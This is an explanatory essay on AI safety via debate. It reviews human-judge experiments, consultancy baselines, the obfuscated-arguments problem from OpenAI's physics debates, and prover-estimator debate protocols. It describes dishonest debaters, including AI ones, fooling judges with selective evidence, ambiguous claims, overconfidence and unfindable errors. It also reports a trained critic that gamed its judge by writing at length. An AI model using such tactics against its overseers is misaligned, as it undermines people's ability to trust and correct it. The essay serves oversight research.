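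Some of the answers could be counterintuitive. Calm, factual debates might be easier to judge than emotional ones, or harder. Wording can also matter. People make some well-known mistakes about probability less often when they read "10 out of 100 patients" than when they read "a 10% chance".

Once developers use debate on questions without known answers, they can't select judges by their accuracy. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Any of these comparisons could favor people who share a popular mistake. Researchers would have to test the comparison on questions with known answers to confirm that it selects accurate judges rather than conventional ones.

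The hope of finding or training "superjudges" rests on Tetlock's forecasting project. Its best amateurs, the superforecasters, stayed ahead for years, so their early success was not luck. They did well with limited time and information, and their skill could be traced to particular habits of thought that improved with practice. Working in teams improved their forecasts further. If judging debates is a similar skill, a developer could test many people and keep the best.

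The analogy has two weak points. First, the project could score forecasters on the questions it was meant to study because the outcomes eventually became known, but nobody can score judges on the questions for which debate is intended. Second, a debater trained against a judge looks for whatever that judge gets wrong, whereas the outcome of an election doesn't depend on what would fool a particular forecaster. A superjudge would therefore need few exploitable weaknesses as well as good average accuracy, and a test on ordinary debates mainly measures the average.

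### What a result would allow a developer to conclude

Irving and Askell worry most that an experiment will make debate appear to work when it doesn't. They find a failure easier to believe, because they expect alignment to get harder as AI systems become more capable. If a human liar with a week's practice can fool the judges, a much stronger AI system presumably can too.

It is also easier to show that honesty fails than that it wins. Showing that it wins requires the honest debater to beat every lie, including the ones nobody has thought of. One lie is enough to show that it fails, provided that no honest reply would have beaten that lie. The P and BPP debate doesn't meet this condition. The judge picked the liar, but the honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if they had known about it. Researchers therefore have to show that the losing debater played well, whether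 they report a failure or a success.

Experiments in which judges fail are also useful. If people misjudge debates about statistics, a developer can train the system to decline such questions and keep debate for other subjects. If they misjudge debates on nearly every subject, learning this early gives researchers more time to develop another method, or governments more time to slow the technology down.

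Irving and Askell think comparisons between sets of debate rules are more likely to last than absolute accuracy figures. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time under one set of rules and 70% under another. Neither figure can be expected to hold against a future AI system, but the first set of rules may well remain the better one. Developers could use such a comparison to decide which rules to use.

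They would not show whether a developer should use debate. Against stronger debaters, the two figures might drop to 45% and 35%. The ranking of the two sets of rules would stay the same, but both would train systems to lie.

Rankings of rules can also reverse as debaters are trained. Letting an untrained critic write at length might help a judge, since a longer explanation can be clearer, but in the DeepMind experiment critics learned in training to use that freedom to beat the judge. Rankings also depend on who is judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's verdicts and that a single adviser arguing for one answer did not, but one of their model judges did no better with debate than with the adviser. A comparison of rules is therefore most convincing when the judges are people and the advantage persists or grows as the debaters get better.

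### From questions with answers to questions without

All of these experiments need an answer key, and debate is meant for questions that have none.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026), including Irving, examine this gap in a different setting. They consider plans to have AI systems take over AI safety research, and argue that the result could be a convincing but badly wrong assessment that the next system is safe, even if no system tries to sabotage the work. The danger comes from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one.

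One way to train a system for such a task is to train it on an easier task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, researchers might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it can then design an experiment that reveals dishonesty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over without evaluating the harder task, and researchers used the easier task because they couldn't evaluate the harder one.

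Human judges' record on detective stories shows how well they do on an easier task than judging an open question in AI safety. The claim that they will also side with the honest debater on such a question is a prediction, and testing them on more detective stories won't confirm it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test question that come closer. One is a task that only experts can evaluate, with experts supplying the answer key and non-experts judging. The other is a recently open research question whose results appeared after the AI system's training data ends, so the researchers know the answer but the system wasn't trained on it.

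Expert opinion is an imperfect standard for grading judges' answers. Irving and Askell accept it as approximate truth, good enough for an informative experiment. But Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiment and then Einstein's theory made it untenable. A debate experiment graded by expert opinion in 1880 would have marked judges wrong for doubting the aether. Using finished research avoids this problem to the extent that later results settled the question.

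Debates on hard questions may also narrow to points that are harder to judge than those in experiments on easy questions. In a typical experiment, the debate narrows to something the judge can check directly, such as a pixel or a quotation. On a fuzzy task, Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the smaller questions to be fuzzy too. For example, a debate about whether a system is safe might narrow to how much one experiment matters, and experts could still disagree about that. Narrowing helps only if the smaller question is easier to judge than the original, and nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

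The other feature is evidence that overlaps in ways nobody has noticed, like the patient's symptoms that might share one harmless cause. Ten papers on a system's safety may be worth little more than one if they all rest on the same unproven assumption about how AI systems work. Each paper can be sound on its own, so a debater who checks them one at a time will find no flaw. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way of combining such evidence. Success in debates decided by one fact would not show that a judge can weigh overlapping evidence, so Bowkis and colleagues propose testing non-experts on questions where the evidence overlaps in complicated ways.

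Researchers can test judges on questions whose right answer is unknown, as long as they know something that shouldn't affect the answer. Irving and Askell describe a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to American employers, varying only whether the name sounded white or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but the decision shouldn't depend on the name. Researchers could have people judge debates about whether to interview each applicant and see whether the gap between the two groups of names shrinks or grows. This test can expose a bad judge, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is good, because someone who always prefers the worse applicant, whatever the name, would also pass.

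Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to close the gap. The first is to find a better way of evaluating the hard task itself, and their example is scalable oversight. When debate is the method under test, this is circular unless some other method can do the evaluating. The second is to understand enough about why skills carry over to predict when they will. For human judges, that would mean studying what causes their mistakes as well as how many they make. If experiments showed that people go wrong mostly when a debate depends on whether two pieces of evidence are independent, a developer could look for debates on open questions that depend on the same kind of judgment, without knowing the answers. The method would catch only the kinds of mistake that had already appeared in an experiment, and training a system to win debates rewards it for finding the others.

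## What have debates judged by people found so far?

A series of physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 mainly exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Other experiments with human judges began in 2022, and the first results were discouraging. In most later experiments, people judged better after reading two opposed debaters than after hearing one adviser who might be lying. They sided with the honest debater between 58% and 88% of the time, depending on the questions and on how much of the evidence they could check.

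### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. The debaters knew the whole story, but the judge didn't. One side argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Fiction is useful because general knowledge barely helps the judge find the answer.

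In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write one convincing argument for each answer. Readers who had not read the full text were no more accurate when they saw these arguments. To make the exchange more like a debate, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals by hired professional writers. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose the answer they defended, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

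The sixteen judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group, and they could look at the story for up to five minutes. They picked the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only quotations from the story, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals. That difference could be due to chance. The result was similar when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

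The comparison made it hard for arguments to show a benefit, because judges without them still had quotations picked out by people who knew the story, and the one-turn experiment had already shown that such quotations help. The two experiments therefore suggest that arguments add little once a judge has the relevant evidence, but they are less informative about a judge who can get the evidence only from the debaters.

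In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked exact quotations so the judge could trust them. Judges could ask questions, and they gave a probability for each answer after every round. They could stop whenever they liked, and each extra round slightly reduced their score.

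This experiment also introduced consultancy as the comparison. In consultancy, a single adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human approval.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. In consultancies, advisers with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The researchers did not assign sessions to the two conditions at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and devised the consultancies only in June. By then, some of the participants were different and others had months of practice.

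When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges questioning it alone were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. An opponent can't add much if the judge can already tell that the answer is wrong. The problem was the debaters, but someone who had tested only GPT-4 would have concluded that debate was useless.

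The researchers also reviewed every debate that the judge got wrong, some of which had several faults. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the lie. Better debaters and stricter rules could fix those errors. But in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. These are failings of the judge, and training a system to win would reward it for causing more of them.

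Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with better results. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each statement, and a copy of the model that had not seen the story chose the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

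Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Judges' confidence helped indicate which verdicts were correct. Judges were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the debated questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

These figures come from judges who were trained and selected. The researchers started with 30 people and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They deliberately did not select judges for accuracy.

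In the experiments with model judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. The judge was more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the honest side gained more from this than the dishonest side did. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. The proposal for debate needs this pattern, but the evidence comes from model judges and from debaters whose statements a model had selected.

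The experiments with hidden stories test whether people can weigh true but selective evidence about a matter on which they have no opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began within five percentage points of even odds. The judges could also rely on the quotations, because they were verified. Khan and colleagues point out that without verification, a liar could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. High accuracy in these experiments is therefore evidence about only part of the premise about judges. The premise also covers judges who already believe the false answer and debates in which nothing can be checked.

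### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancies, one copy argued for an answer assigned at random. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

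| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The figures in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are the gaps between debate and consultancy at the end. The gap is larger for mainstream judges mostly because the lone adviser made them worse. The sceptics' gap could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' gaps could be too, once Rahman and colleagues allow for each person having judged several claims.

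Sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general outlook evidently did little to push them towards wrong answers on these claims. Comparing the two groups is therefore a weak test of belief bias. The results for judges who were initially wrong about the claim itself are a better test.

| Judge's confidence before the debate | Wrong answers that debate corrected | Right answers that debate overturned |
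|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Above 70% | 33.3% | 13.1% |

The honest debater won only a third of the time in front of a judge who was confidently wrong. Judges' stubbornness may not explain all of this, since some of these debates may have been about the claims with the most convincing false side. But a third is still well below the half that the premise requires, even though both sides could cite evidence.

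Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Someone who always answered "50%", without leaning either way, would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than judges did after a debate but better than they did after a consultancy.

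### How hard is consultancy to beat?

In these studies, judges did better with debate than with an adviser who was wrong half the time. A judge who trusted that adviser completely would be right only half the time, and people do tend to trust the adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right, but only about 37% of the time when the adviser was wrong.

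Those two figures give an estimate of how people would have done with a more accurate adviser. If the adviser had been right 70% of the time, and people had trusted it to the same degree, they would have been right about 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 = 70% of the time, the same as with debate. With an even more accurate adviser, they would have done better than with debate.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue for a tougher comparison called open consultancy, in which the model defends whichever answer it thinks is right. They know of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with people judging a leading model.

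Their own first experiment came closest to a debate. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could chat freely with GPT-3.5. Half also saw a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People with the model's help | 69% |
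| People with the model's help and a one-turn debate | 73% |

People with the model's help did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw the debates roughly matched it. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because neither side in the debates could respond to the other, but it shows that a method can beat unaided people and still be worse than accepting the model's answers.

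In the main study, which did not test debate, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide the research. After about 16 hours of research each, participants in the two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

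Participants had also become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. But several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as a sign it was right. The suggested questions didn't help much. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

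In a debate, an opponent has a reason to look for the contradicting evidence that these participants missed. The main study shows that giving people sources and time is no substitute for such an opponent, at least on subjects where they don't know what to look for, but it can't show whether they would have used the evidence well.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The transcripts suggest that on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, people may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't, rather than drawing out the truth by cross-examination, as the result had seemed to show. Conversations that ended in a right answer contained 4.5 messages from the person on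 average, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they sent no messages.

Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, which could also explain the correlation. The correlation also did not appear in the other half of the experiment, which used QuALITY stories, where prior knowledge doesn't help. But if Recchia and colleagues are right about MMLU, the participants improved on the model without being able to tell when it was wrong, which a debate judge needs to be able to do. The strategy also stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

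### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro and colleagues' study from October 2026 is the most recent with human judges. It addresses a weakness in Rahman and colleagues' design by choosing pairs of beliefs that fit together. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe that in the 1970s the United States merely funded research into supersonic passenger flight. In fact, it banned such flights. The researchers first asked each person about the general belief, then about the specific claim. Each person read only one debate, so an earlier debate could not affect anyone's verdict.

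Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). In the consultancies, where one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended an answer assigned at random, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges' confidence increased in both conditions, but it increased more in the consultancies, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The p-value applies to the change from before to after. It doesn't show that judges ended up better than a coin toss, which the premise requires. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 53 (57.6%) were right. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy, with 80 people in the consultancy group, could also be due to chance.

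The study also contains evidence from two other groups, who read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with either other people or two AI models. Carro and colleagues treat these verdicts as independent, and the three groups can be added together once the percentages are converted into numbers of people.

| People who read a debate | Number | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
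|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 92 | 38 (41%) | 53 (58%) | 19 | 4 |
| Later discussed it with people | 127 | 66 (52%) | 80 (63%) | 21 | 7 |
| Later discussed it with AI models | 105 | 53 (50%) | 57 (54%) | 18 | 14 |
| All three groups | 324 | 157 (48%) | 190 (59%) | 58 | 25 |

The combined result is better established than the headline figure. Of 324 people, 190 (59%) were right, and the interval of about 53% to 64% excludes chance, although it should be somewhat wider because all the debates came from the same ten topics. The gain is smaller, at ten points. The group behind the headline figure gained sixteen, but it had started unusually low.

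The combined figure also doesn't show how much accuracy differed depending on the general belief judges started with. Among the 143 people across the three groups who began with the false general belief, debate raised accuracy on the specific claim from 28% to 44%. The dishonest debater still won more often than not, though the interval around the 44%, about 36% to 52%, doesn't quite rule out an even contest. Among those who began with the true general belief, accuracy rose from 65% to 70%.

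If a developer trained a system on the verdicts of judges like the 143, the training would tend to reward the lie. Including judges who already hold the true belief raises average accuracy above one half, but that depends on about half the judges starting out right. On a question where nearly everyone starts out wrong, the average would presumably be closer to 44% than to 59%.

The judges also could not look anything up, and no software verified what the debaters told them. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that the government's research had shown supersonic travel was not viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Unless they already knew about Concorde, judges had only two confident assertions to choose between. Being unable to check claims may help explain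 why people did so much worse here than in the experiments with hidden stories, though the judges in those experiments were also trained and, in Khan and colleagues' study, selected.

Judges who were more confident were more often right. In a pool of people who had judged alone or gone on to discuss the debate, 61.3% were right overall, rising to 74.0% among those at least 75% confident and 75.0% among those at least 85% confident. A developer could use this to discard doubtful verdicts, but the 85% cut-off kept only 27.6% of them, so the developer would have to collect three or four times as many to end up with the same number. Doing this after consultancies would be risky, because there people became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

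Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals, which they might if different people make different mistakes. They sorted existing verdicts into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote gave 62.5%, so weighting by confidence added only two correct groups. In the 36 groups where most members had started with the false general belief, weighted voting was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

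These groups existed only in the analysis, so their members never talked to each other. When people did discuss a debate for a few minutes, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Those without an assigned belief often knew the answer already. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before it read a debate, which left little room to improve. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. The instructions also told models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model's failure to change its mind may reflect how it interpreted confusing instructions more than how it weighed the arguments.

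The study has limits that apply to people and models alike. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. The questions are obscure but simple, and a single known fact can often decide them. A person judging a debate about AI safety would have to follow reasoning that no single fact can settle.

By Recchia and colleagues' standard, debate does poorly here. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the same questions correctly without debate, so a person who accepted its answers would have done far better than one who read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing. But someone who relied on GPT-5.2 would have no protection if its answers were deceptive. Debate is meant for that situation, which a comparison with a usually honest model can't test.

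### Debaters nobody trained to beat people

How much the human experiments say about the premise about judges depends on how hard their debaters had searched for the best lie.

| Experiment | Debaters | What pushed them to win over human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People who knew the text | The task of writing convincing arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Professional writers | Bonuses when judges chose their answer |
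| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters; GPT-4 | Scores, rankings and feedback for the people; instructions for GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 Turbo | Instructions, plus selection by a model from 16 drafts |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Instructions |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5 | Instructions |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Instructions |

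None of these experiments trained an AI debater on the verdicts of human judges. The students in Michael and colleagues' study came closest to such training. They saw the right answer and the judge's verdict after every debate, competed on separate leaderboards for honest and dishonest debaters, and could adapt over several months to judges they met repeatedly. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that there may be winning dishonest strategies that their debaters failed to find or gave up on too easily. Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters to persuade a language model, which may not share people's weaknesses.

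The accuracy figures are therefore averages over the lies that these debaters happened to tell. Judges could be right 88% of the time against those lies and still be fooled most of the time by a different one. No search for weak spots in human judges has been as thorough as the 2018 computer search for weak spots in the digit-recognising program.

Training would improve the honest side too, so the figures aren't an upper limit either. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found that, in debates the judge got wrong, the most common fault was an honest debater making poor use of the evidence. Training might also raise the 44% among Carro and colleagues' judges with false beliefs to above one half, since Claude Opus 4.5 had no practice at changing such people's minds.

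Experiments with model judges give some idea of which side gains more, but their results conflict. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a language model learned to debate by arguing against copies of itself. On the easier questions, a model judge was right 82.5% of the time after debates and 73.5% after consultancies with a single adviser; on the harder ones, it was right 65.7% and 56.7% of the time. Debate's lead was nine points on both sets. But two-turn debates left the judge no more accurate than one-turn debates, so the gain may not have come from debaters refuting each other. In the Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics, by contrast, the critic learned to win by writing at length until the researchers limited how much it could write.

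Researchers could already run a version of the missing experiment with people. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a predictor of opinion change to choose an AI's replies, though the AI had no opponent. Researchers could train a similar predictor on people's verdicts, use it to choose both sides' replies in a debate, and test the debaters on new judges. If the honest side won a larger share of verdicts as the selection became stricter, that would be the first direct evidence that pressure to win over people favours the truth. A falling share would mean that even a protocol that now gives 88% accuracy could end up training systems to lie.

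## If people judge well, is the guarantee then secure?

Debate needs good judges because every version ends with somebody deciding a disputed point. But a judge who can't check an argument unaided can act only on the mistakes a debater points out, and an honest debater may know that the other side's argument is wrong without being able to say where. When researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics, they found that this happens easily.

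### What went wrong in the physics debates

The project, first described by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*, used researchers and hired contractors as debaters. One side argued for the right answer to a counterintuitive physics problem and the other for a wrong answer. The problems involved objects such as an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that the first judges, recruited from an online platform, judged badly, partly because they seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful people who could not have solved the debate problems alone, which is the kind of judge that debate has to work with.

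The liars also had tactics that the team could defeat by changing the rules. Some avoided precise answers, so the team made each side state explicit claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim. Others made an ambiguous statement early and later chose its most convenient meaning. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, without access to what followed. The human debaters couldn't be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

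A liar could also claim to be 99.99% sure of something that was 98% likely. The claim would look better than the honest figure 98 times in 100, so the team replaced simple wins with a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence.

None of these changes solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could still build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake.

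### A mistake that nobody can find

In the debate about primes up to 100, Bob won because he could always tell which part of the range contained Alice's mistake. Suppose Alice instead claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

Alice picks a number X and claims separately that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he disputes a true claim, Alice splits that range again, and the debate narrows to a range that contains no factors. Even Carol, the invented judge who worked out for herself that 91 = 7 × 13, would check the final statement, find that it is true, and let Alice win.

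Barnes and Christiano show that a liar can construct such an argument for any false claim in formal logic. Imagine three coins, A, B and C, under cups that nobody can lift. Alice supports her false claim with two statements:

- S1: Coin A shows heads.
- S2: If coin A shows heads, my claim is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So S2 is false if coin A shows heads, and S1 is false if it shows tails. Alice then supports S1 and S2 with two more statements each.

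| Alice's statement | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If coin B shows heads, S1 is true | A shows tails, B shows heads |
| If the statement in the row above is true, S1 is true | A shows tails, B shows tails |
| If coin C shows heads, S2 is true | A shows heads, C shows heads |
| If the statement in the row above is true, S2 is true | A shows heads, C shows tails |

Exactly one of the four statements is false however the coins landed, and each is equally likely to be the false one. If Bob has to name it, he is right a quarter of the time. Alice can keep splitting statements in the same way. After ten levels she has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

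In a physics debate, plausible statements about physics take the place of the coins. Alice picks a statement that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that it is true and that it supports her answer, then defends both points in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support her answer easily.

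A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments, and two of these already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in. To side with the honest debater on the final steps, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they consider probably unreasonable. A liar can also claim that an honest argument contains a mistake he can't find, just as an honest debater does about an obfuscated argument.

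The honest debater could try to persuade the judge that this kind of argument is suspicious. This might work for RSA-2048, because the judge could learn that factors are hard to find, so a failure to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano accept that this example would probably not defeat debate. But a physicist may be suspicious of an argument because, after solving hundreds of problems, they sense that its approach is needlessly messy, and that is hard to prove to a layperson.

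Debaters could instead write out their whole argument for someone to check. This works if the argument is short enough, but it gives up the hope that checking one line of argument could replace checking a vast number of others. Doubly-efficient debate, described above, avoids obfuscation this way and has the same limitation.

### Why the theorems had missed it

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a mistake if there is one. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the theorem to harder problems, but they kept this assumption. They expected real debaters to fall short of it and hoped that clever ways of representing a problem would compensate.

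They also acknowledge that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might sometimes take too much computation. The experiments' new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could create this situation deliberately, apparently on every physics question the team was studying.

This is good evidence that the tactic exists, but not evidence of how often it would succeed. Barnes and Christiano published example arguments instead of win rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. They found it less clear that the tactic helped liars in debates without a fixed structure, because liars had simpler tricks available there.

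The finding also affects how to interpret a debate that ends in the wrong verdict. Choosing or training judges better would help if the honest debater identified the mistake and the judge ignored it, but not if neither debater could have found the mistake.

### Paying for calibrated doubt

In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of her statements is to be true.

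1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, until a person judges the last one.

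Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round, his error is the difference between his probability and the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between his probability and what his probabilities for the next set of subclaims imply, so he is penalized if he changes his story.

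In the coin example, Bob says that exactly one of the four statements is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true, which agrees with his view that Alice's claim is false. Alice can pick a statement and say that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 if the statement is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. If she can't tell which statement is false either, she gains ¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0 on average, so hiding the mistake earns her nothing.

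If Alice could tell which statement was false, she could profit by choosing a true one, so Bob must be able to work out whatever she can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gains from such bets as small as desired, with computing effort comparable to hers. But his effort could be much greater than hers if there are many subclaims, because the bound on it contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With four subclaims that factor is 4,096, and with ten it is about a billion.

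Bob's freedom to express doubt also lets him attack true arguments. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof with 100 steps, and Bob claims that exactly one step is wrong and that each step therefore has a 99% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on any step, so Alice gains very little by exposing him.

The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, because a single wrong step is enough to ruin it. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn that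 majority, so ρ is 4.

If Alice can support a correct answer only with an unstable argument, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness but not for safety, because the protocol doesn't reward unstable false arguments either. Training would push Alice to look for a stable argument if one exists. For mathematical proofs, which can fail at any step, they suggest checking the proof by computer and keeping debate for less precise claims.

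Even if people judge well, the guarantee is only that training rewards Alice for being right on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question can still be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his best response (a Stackelberg equilibrium), so developers would have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice during training. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter.

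The mathematics also needed correcting, because an earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors.

### Honesty on every question

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In this version, Alice answers the main question and every subclaim. Bob first calculates whether her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in those answers. If it is, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, weighted by how much each matters to the conclusion. Alice and Bob repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until a person judges a single point, and Alice wins if her answer to it matches the person's.

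Suppose Alice says that 60 of 90 published papers support a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees a majority would settle the matter. If there is no majority, at least 15 of her 60 papers don't support the assumption, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support it, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion. Bob points this out and wins, even if all 50 papers are sound.

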